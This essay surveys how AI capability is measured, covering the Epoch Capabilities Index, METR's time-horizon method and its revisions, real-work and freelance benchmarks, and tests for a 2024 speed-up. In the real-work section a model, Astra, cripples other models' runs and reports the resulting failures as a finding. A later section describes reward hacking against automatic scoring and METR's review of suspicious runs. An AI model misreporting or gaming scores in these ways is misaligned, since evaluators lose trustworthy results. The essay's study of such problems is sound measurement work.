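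### Whether capability has a y-axis

A more basic criticism is that there is no good scale for AI capability, however many skills the model includes. To measure a rate of progress, researchers have to use scores to estimate whatever the tests measure, and then use that to estimate the capability people care about. If both estimates are rough, they can still rank systems, but they can't show how far apart the systems are. A pupil who gets 80% in an arithmetic exam is probably better at arithmetic than one who gets 40%, but not necessarily twice as good.

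The S-curve determines the spacing of scores on the index, and the fit assumes that the curve differs between benchmarks only in difficulty and slope.

The assumption that all benchmarks share a curve shape matters because researchers keep designing new benchmarks to separate current models. If models began to improve more slowly while new benchmarks became more sensitive to small improvements, raw scores could keep rising at the old rate. The fit can distinguish this from steady progress because it estimates each benchmark's slope, but only if the curves do share a shape. If each benchmark's curve can have a different shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

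The subjects of the tests change as well. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are particularly good at. Adding these benchmarks makes the index reflect those skills more heavily, which is one proposed explanation for its apparent speed-up in 2024. Examiners face a similar problem when they link school tests for successive age groups, because the linking method can determine whether children seem to learn faster or slower as they get older.

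Better tests would not remove the problem entirely. If every benchmark had the same slope, the index would work like an Elo rating and be a proper interval scale for answering benchmark questions. Such a scale is enough for chess, because being good at chess largely consists of winning, but being good at mathematics involves more than answering set questions. Similarly, a typing test has an exact unit, but a secretary who types twice as fast isn't twice as good at the job.

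Defenders of the index can reply that a scale may be useful without being the only correct one. The index allows for the difficulty of each test, and its predictions can be checked against scores on other tests. People used mercury and alcohol thermometers, whose degrees differed slightly in size, long before physicists had a theory of temperature they could use to determine which was right.

The choice of curve also matters less to the overall picture than critics suggest. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models, so a chart of either looks much the same. The index has the advantage of depending less on how often companies release models. If a company releases ten small upgrades instead of one large one, the last upgrade ranks ten places higher instead of one, but its ECI should be about the same either way.

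Each side is right about some comparisons. The index is good enough to tell large gaps from small ones. Claude Fable 5.2 is about 48 points above GPT-4 and five above GPT-6 Astra, and no plausible curve or choice of tests would make the second gap larger than the first. The index is much less convincing as evidence that general capability rose by 16 points in one year and 13 in another, because the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 shifts by more than three points when only the subject changes. The critics are therefore right about modest changes of pace, which people often want to measure with the index.

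### Whether the gains reach ordinary work

Progress on an index matters more if it carries over to work that nobody designed as a benchmark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

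A score of 65% doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission if an employee had made it.

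*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further test in November, again with six models. None met the employee standard, including the two that lead the ECI. Epoch would therefore still check Fable 5.2's work, despite its record index score.

But a pass mark can hide a lot of improvement. When Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his job in an earlier trial, AI failed every task. By October, Hong and her co-authors had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful but holds down the average score. The scores won't form a reliable capability series unless Epoch also keeps a fixed set of tasks.

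Freelance work gives a clearer measure of change. The Remote Labor Index is the share of real projects in fields such as architecture and video on which human judges rate an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. This is a sevenfold increase in the odds, the same step on the S-curve as a rise from 50% to 88%.

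Some of the improvement came from better software around the models, and Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* suggests that the first tests probably understated what the models of the time could do. It also points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would mean that people delegate more of their work to AI, as programmers already do, not that AI can do whole jobs. Still, models that score higher on benchmarks have also become better at paid work, although they still can't complete most of the projects.

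Reliability may explain part of the remaining gap. A benchmark score is usually an average, and a model that succeeds 97% of the time may still need someone to check everything it does. Kelly and colleagues measured consistency directly, using 136 families of four closely related tasks. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each of 18 models tried every task six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 attempts right if it tried each of the four tasks in a family four times.

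Requiring four correct answers in a row is a severe standard. A model that gets a task right on five of six attempts scores 83% for a single try. It scores 33% for four in a row, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those six attempts leave out the failure.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged 86% when all 16 attempts at a task had to be correct. With an independent 3% chance of failure on each attempt, that average would have been about 61%. The models were more consistent than that because their failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on every attempt and half from tasks that it sometimes got right.

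The results also show how much the index leaves out. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two leaders on the ECI, came first and ninth, with 92% and 74%. Fable 5.2 sometimes refused to answer or ran out of space, but counting those attempts as correct raises its score only to 77%. Its weakest area was vision, where it was fully consistent on 62% of families, compared with Astra's 90%. Even so, reliability improved along with the index from one version to the next, as Fable 5.1 had scored only 50% overall.

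The 86% doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people, because the researchers didn't ask people to do each family of tasks 16 times. People got 91% of the original tasks, one per family, right on a single attempt, after the researchers had removed the tasks that too many people missed. Failures are also more common on this test than in everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed.

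## Measuring machines by how long tasks take people

An ECI score of 174 means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports results in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in this unit, that it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. It is not how long the model can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

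### From timed people to a horizon

METR starts with self-contained software tasks that a program can score. It pays engineers to do each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Suppose three engineers finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and a fourth gives up after two hours. The failed attempt doesn't count, so the task's length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, uses the geometric mean because it predicted models' results better than the ordinary average.

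An AI agent, which is a model plus software that lets it run commands and use tools, then attempts every task several times. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on what people achieved. The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

success probability = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%.

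Suppose the fit gives one agent a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.69, which means doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A later agent has the same β and a horizon of two hours.

| Human time for the task | Agent with a 1-hour horizon | Agent with a 2-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
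| 8 hours | 11% | 20% |

The first agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's real curves are slightly flatter, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons.

The later agent's odds of success are twice as high on every task, which in chess would be a gain of 120 Elo points. A time horizon is therefore an ability score much like those of item response theory, except that METR sets each task's difficulty by how long the task takes people instead of estimating it from the machines' results.

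At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that an agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the fitted curves would predict about 60%. Running an agent more often on the same tasks therefore adds little information, and a precise estimate of its horizon requires many different tasks.

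### How one-second tasks extend the series to 2019

The original study combined three sets of tasks, 170 in all.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a training script for a language model run faster |

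Professionals with an average of about five years' experience did most of the timed work. They and METR's staff made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The researchers had to estimate the times of 21 HCAST tasks.

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. The best available model's horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

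The series reaches back to 2019 only because it includes very short tasks. HCAST's easiest tasks take a person about a minute, which is too long to measure GPT-2 or GPT-3, so the researchers wrote SWAA, a set of shorter tasks that represent single steps in a programmer's work. They wrote the questions before testing any model on them, to avoid favouring one generation over another. Two of the old models were no longer available, so the researchers used substitutes that OpenAI describes as equivalent to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

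METR's usual set-up adds seconds or even tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much when timing a one-second task, so its staff answered the SWAA questions in a purpose-built web application. The recorded times exclude reading the general instructions. HCAST times do include such overhead. When the researchers watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they found that reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

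A minute of HCAST time therefore represents less work than a minute of SWAA time would, and few tasks fall between the two sets in length. Success rates jump where the sets meet. But this mismatch probably has only a small effect on the trend. Going from 2 seconds to 110 minutes takes almost twelve doublings. If every HCAST time were twice as long as it should be relative to SWAA, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the true doubling time would be about 9% longer than the measured one.

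Many SWAA questions are multiple choice, so a model that guesses will get some right. The original fit did not correct for this, which may have overstated GPT-2's ability and made later growth look slightly slower than it was.

Kwa and colleagues also measured growth from 2023 to 2025 without the short SWAA tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the rate within 11% of the long-run rate, while the revision puts it about 20% higher. Both results suggest that the short tasks don't create the trend, but the check doesn't cover the years when SWAA mattered most.

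### Version 1.1 and the limit at 16 hours

METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that most tasks behind the first estimates took people eight hours or less, so tasks hard enough to test the best models were running out. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, bringing the total to 228. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

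On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, roughly 20% faster than METR had previously estimated. Doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by 6.9 each year, while doubling every 207 days multiplies it by 3.4. The two rates cover different periods and different tasks. METR did not re-estimate models from before 2023, so a chart from 2019 to 2026 combines results from two versions of the test.

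METR corrected its figures again on 3 March 2026, after finding a mistake in the regularization of its curves. Regularization is a penalty that discourages extreme values when data are scarce. Too strong a penalty flattens the curve. If a model succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so such mistakes matter most for the newest models.

Two days after the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

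| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Cotra |

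The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly sixteen months of progress at the recent rate. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the apparent increase from 5 hours to 12 is weak evidence of how much better it was.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. Once a model solves nearly all the test tasks, its measured time horizon depends on a few of the longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them.

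METR has published no estimate for some models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. It says that it has limited capacity, that one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that it publishes only estimates it is confident in. For each model, its staff have to choose suitable software, make about a thousand runs, repair tasks that break and check whether the model cheated. Like the Swedish chess list, the series may understate what the best models can do, because a small team can't test every strong system.

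METR published a further update on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new test includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

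Longer tasks extend the test's range, but measuring how long people take on them is expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take about a month of expert labour, and nearly half of the original attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed.

### When the human times are wrong

In version 1.1, 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates because METR had no valid timed result for those tasks. Cotra notes that this is more common for long tasks, which now determine the scores of the best models.

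Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are. In the earlier example, the four engineers spent 310 minutes producing three solutions, or 103 minutes per solution, while the official length was 60 minutes. METR left out failures because its payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another task, and some lacked the right expertise, so their failures were weak evidence of the task's difficulty. If METR had calculated a horizon for the people who attempted its tasks as it does for models, it would have been about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.

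The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

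The doubling time is more stable because scaling every task length by the same factor scales every horizon by that factor, which moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. Errors that grow with task length do change the slope. Suppose METR's times were right for one-minute tasks, but eight-hour tasks really took 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. Progress across that range would then be about 11% faster than reported.

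ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible error of this kind. If stronger engineers did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than the average engineer would need, and progress would again be faster than reported. Settling this would require METR to release more data about who did which task.

The people whom METR times also don't know the code they are working on, unlike most programmers at work. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from one of METR's own software projects and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

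AI agents' results on these problems matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the ratio between the two groups' times were the same elsewhere, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knew the project well. The comparison covered only a few problems, but it shows that "human time" can vary tenfold depending on who does the task.

### Steps of unequal size

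Even if human times were measured perfectly, each doubling of the horizon might not represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, then compared difficulty with human time. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. The data roughly fit that assumption except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder than shorter ones.

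A model needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. The new horizons differed most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's published error margins.

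Their analysis also partly supports METR's chart. They calculated an ability score for each model from its results on all the tasks, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). Their own corrected horizons matched the scores less closely. So the published trend may be a good measure of ability on these tasks even where it's a poor guide to how long a task a model can do.

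This reassurance applies only to the existing tasks, the longest of which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in the same way for tasks that take weeks. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a working month, or 167 hours, because new employees often begin to be useful after about that long. A working month is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The best model would reach it in mid-2027 if the doubling time is 131 days, or in spring 2028 if it is 207 days, provided that the scale means the same thing at 167 hours as at 12.

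### Clean tasks, cheating and ordinary work

Automatic scoring makes the test affordable, but it also lets agents cheat. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear cases of reward hacking, in which a system gets an impossibly high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR now uses software to find suspicious runs and has several people review them before it calculates a horizon.

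Undetected cheating could matter most on long tasks, where honest successes are rare. In the example above, an agent with a two-hour horizon solves 20% of eight-hour tasks. If it also cheated undetected on another 13% of runs, its measured success rate of 33% would match that expected of an agent with a four-hour horizon.

The choice of tasks affects the measured speed of progress as well as the level. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software projects. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Part of the gap probably comes from the human times, which in SWE-bench are guesses at how long an engineer who already knows the code would take. They seem too low for the easiest repairs, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the later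 growth too steep.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and involve no colleagues or competitors, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the set. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison can't show how models do when success is a matter of judgement.

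The November update tested this directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither kind of work can be checked quickly and automatically, which also makes it harder to train models on it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google. Those estimates were converted from models' ECI scores rather than measured by METR, and they are at a level where METR calls its own measurements unreliable. Some of the gap may also come from whose time is measured. If the companies' figures use the time of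 staff who know the work, the contractor comparison alone would explain a factor of 5 to 18. Naam's evidence is still a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace a day and a half of an employee's work.

### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or using websites were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates.

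Driving improved much more slowly. METR took reports of how far Tesla's driver-assistance system travels before a person intervenes and converted the distance to time. If interventions happen at random and once an hour on average, the car has an even chance of driving 42 minutes without one, so its 50% horizon is 42 minutes. By this measure, the Tesla system's horizon took about 20 months to double. METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

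The human times in these comparisons are rough. METR researcher Thomas Kwa set the times for one set of mathematics problems by attempting 28 questions. For programming contests, Kwa assumed easy, medium and hard problems take about 8, 20 and 40 minutes. Most benchmarks reported only overall scores or scores for a few groups of questions, so METR sometimes had to assume the slope β as well. The broad agreement among intellectual tasks is more convincing than any single doubling time.

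For some tasks, human time is the wrong measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which METR regards as meaningless. A question about a long video may concern only a few moments, so length adds little difficulty. Similarly, the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether the model o1 could do it.

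### Machines from before 2019

METR's tasks can't measure earlier machines, since a chess engine or a speech recogniser would fail every one, even those that take a person a second. Researchers could instead calculate separate horizons for single skills. METR suggests trying the old image-recognition tests MNIST and ImageNet to get a longer trend. But people can read most of MNIST's handwritten digits in about a second, so there would be few long tasks for finding the length at which a program's success falls to 50%.

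Speech recognition has a different problem, which is that longer recordings take longer to transcribe mostly because they contain more sentences. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because separate people could do them in parallel. By the same rule, an hour of speech is mostly a collection of short tasks.

At chess, machines have gone far beyond the useful range of the scale. METR cites a suggestion by Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind the studies of training efficiency, that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years. A person given a year to think about one move might still not match a modern engine, and nobody could run enough such trials to tell a horizon of one year from one of ten. Early computers would also have very long horizons at arithmetic, since they could do in minutes what would have taken a clerk months. On a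 shared chart, a 1950s computer would then rank far above GPT-4, which has a horizon of four minutes.

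## Whether the series show acceleration

The recent scales do not cover older machines, so researchers have only a few years of data for judging whether general capability is improving faster. Acceleration here means more ECI points a year or a shorter doubling time for METR's time horizons. Both measures began to rise faster at some point in 2024, but it is harder to tell whether that was a single change of pace or the start of a continuing acceleration.

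### Testing for a change of pace

The simplest test compares a straight line with a line that bends once:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time, T is the date of the bend, b is the pace before it and b + c is the pace after it. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because it becomes the straight one when c is zero. Researchers therefore penalize it for its two extra parameters, c and T. Two standard measures, AIC and BIC, add such a penalty to the misfit, so lower values are better. BIC's penalty is larger than AIC's when there are more than seven data points.

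In a stricter test, researchers fit each curve only to the models released before some date, then measure how far off its forecasts are for later models. A flexible curve that has fitted noise tends to forecast badly.

Neither test works until enough time has passed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues added accelerations to simulated data and found that their method could detect rapid ones, though real models may not fit the simulation's assumptions. Recent ECI scores give a rough estimate of the delay. Record-setting models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and a new record comes about every two months. An estimate of the pace from six months of records has a standard error of about 3 points a year, and a full year of records reduces that to about 1.4. A doubling from 7 points a year to 14 should therefore be visible within a year,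 but a rise from 14 to 16 could easily go unnoticed.

### The bend in April 2024

In December 2025 Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the ECI scores of 17 models that had each set a new record since December 2021. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the date that gave the smallest errors.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
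| Pace after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

If progress had continued at the old pace, the best model of November 2025 would have scored about 11 points lower, roughly the score OpenAI's o1 had eleven months earlier.

The bent line had a lower AIC than the straight line (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time. That is fairly good evidence for the bend, but these scores count only one extra parameter for the bent line, and searching over 5,000 dates gives it more freedom than that. Counting one more parameter would cut its lead on BIC from 3.4 to less than 1.

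Only six of the 17 models came out before the bend, and their scores did not rise steadily. The frontier rose from 104 to 119 between December 2021 and March 2022, then gained eight points in the next two years. The March 2022 score is GPT-3.5's, which has an interval of 104 to 122. The early pace of 8.3 points a year therefore averages a fast rise and a much slower one, and it depends on some very uncertain scores. Epoch reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

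The same method found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch treats this as consistent with the ECI's acceleration, also in 2024, and 40% does lie within the ECI's interval for the speedup. But if 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the ECI result implies that doublings rose from 1.7 to 3.1 a year, an increase of 85%.

### Four metrics and eight curves

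The December analysis compared a bend only with a straight line, so it could not distinguish a bend from a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves on four metrics. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The researchers built the other two by applying item response theory to results on individual questions. One combined several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, and the other used WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

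| Curve | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| A line with at most one break | Constant, or changes once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises steadily, at a rate set by the exponent |
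| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a definite date |

For each metric, the researchers fitted every curve to an early stretch of data and measured its errors on all the later data. They then added one observation, refitted and repeated. For the ECI, the first stretch ended in June 2024. They measured errors on the next model and over periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had chosen the 6-month period in advance as the main test.

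They also prepared the data in four ways, in case the choice of models mattered. One version kept only record-setters, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the frontier a value for every day, either by holding it flat between records or by drawing a line from one record to the next. Drawing the line prevents a company that releases many small upgrades from seeming to progress faster. To see which curves were nearly as good as the best, the researchers repeatedly dropped single models or blocks of days. They counted a curve as nearly as good if it beat the best overall curve in at least 5% of these trials.

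Progress sped up on three of the four metrics, whichever way the researchers prepared the data. On those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth metric, WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

The winning curve had an advantage over the others. Anyone who uses it to forecast has to know which future models will be reasoning models. The researchers also included it in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had mattered, so although they fitted the curves without the later data, that data could still influence which curves they chose.

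Several of the steepening curves also forecast well, and a six-month test is unlikely to distinguish them from a straight line. If the ECI were rising by 14 points a year, it would gain 7.0 points in the next six months at a constant pace, or 7.6 points if the pace were doubling every two years. The difference is half the usual scatter of a single model. After two years the gains would be 28 and 40 points, which would be easy to tell apart, but reasoning models had existed for only 19 months when Epoch published its study.

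### How much of the change came with reasoning models

Epoch AI updated the comparison with data to September 2026. The record ECI score for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The record for other models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Under Epoch's simple sorting rule, every model released after GPT-4.5 counts as a reasoning model.

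The two fitted lines are 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models came out, equal to almost nine months of progress at the slower pace. This jump helps explain why the bend in the earlier analysis came five months before there were any reasoning models. A bent line is continuous, so when it is fitted to data with a jump, it steepens before the jump. The faster line, extended backwards, meets the slower one in early February 2024. A jump in September would therefore produce a bend at about April 2024, where the earlier analysis found it.

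But models without reasoning seem to have sped up too. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus set a new record with only 126.5. Over the next twelve months, the record for these models rose by 11 points. If GPT-4 is left out, the line fitted to them rises by 11 points a year instead of 6, much closer to the 14 for reasoning models.

The apparent gap between reasoning models and ordinary models depends heavily on GPT-4's uncertain score. If the true score was near the bottom of its 90% interval, progress did not stall in 2023. If the central estimate is right, something sped up progress in ordinary models as well, perhaps better training data. Laboratories may also have trained later ordinary models partly on text written by reasoning models, which would make the two kinds less distinct.

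The reasoning models show little sign of a further change in pace up to mid-2026. Lines fitted separately to the record-setters up to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 onwards rise by 14 and 17 points a year, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November is more suggestive of a change. Epoch's trend gave 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174 for the next record. A score at the edge of that interval would be mildly surprising if the pace had stayed the same, though the 174 also comes from the newer, Bayesian version of the index.

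### What could have changed in 2024

Epoch doesn't attribute the change to reasoning alone. Within a few months, laboratories began letting models write out long chains of reasoning, using more computation for each answer, and training with far more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempts succeed. The data can't separate the effects of these three practices.

If reinforcement learning was the main cause, the gain could be temporary. The Alignment Forum commenter matheus popst argues that laboratories are scaling up much costlier methods from very low starting points. Suppose a laboratory's training budget grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow 40-fold a year for two years, but by then it takes up the whole budget and can grow only fourfold a year.

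The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicts on these grounds that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared in the ECI by November 2026. That doesn't refute the argument, since nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly how much they spend on reinforcement learning. The LessWrong commenter dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may now be too high to double again. If that is right and the gain was temporary, the pace should fall soon.

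The change may also be narrower than the ECI suggests. The three metrics that sped up mostly measure mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. But WeirdML, which didn't speed up, also consists of programming tasks. Epoch attributes this to WeirdML giving a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not emphasised. Acceleration may therefore depend on whether laboratories train for a benchmark's conditions rather than on its subject. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could have missed a real change.

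The three metrics are not independent evidence, either, because FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME contribute to both the ECI and the mathematics index. If those benchmarks exaggerate the improvement, they do so in both series. dprkay points out that the index might even tend towards straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to new models and developers train models in response to benchmarks.

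Time horizons are a better check because they come from separate tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which probably distorts time horizons in the opposite direction. The best models crossed most of this stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it made growth look faster just before the bend. Correcting for it would make the later speed-up larger.

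Growth in training compute does not explain the 2024 change well. If compute raises capability as much as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, adding 7 ECI points a year through compute alone would require compute growth to rise from about fourfold a year to about 24-fold. Compute growth did not rise nearly that much, and according to Anson Ho, training compute barely grew in the year to February 2026.

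Compute could also have an indirect effect. Researchers need it to test new methods, so a laboratory that buys more compute will also make more discoveries. If time horizons depend on compute both directly and through research, their growth rate could be proportional to that of compute. For horizons to grow 40% faster, compute would then have to grow about sevenfold a year instead of fourfold, which is still a large change. The compute used to run models is a more likely contributor, since reasoning models use far more of it for each answer.

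AI systems' help with research came too late to explain the bend. According to matheus popst, the ECI sped up at least 18 months before models were good enough to help researchers much, which means models became that useful in about autumn 2025. METR's research on programmers fits this timing, since models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down and only later ones sped them up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

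By late 2025 AI assistance had become a plausible cause of faster progress, and METR studied its effect inside one company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

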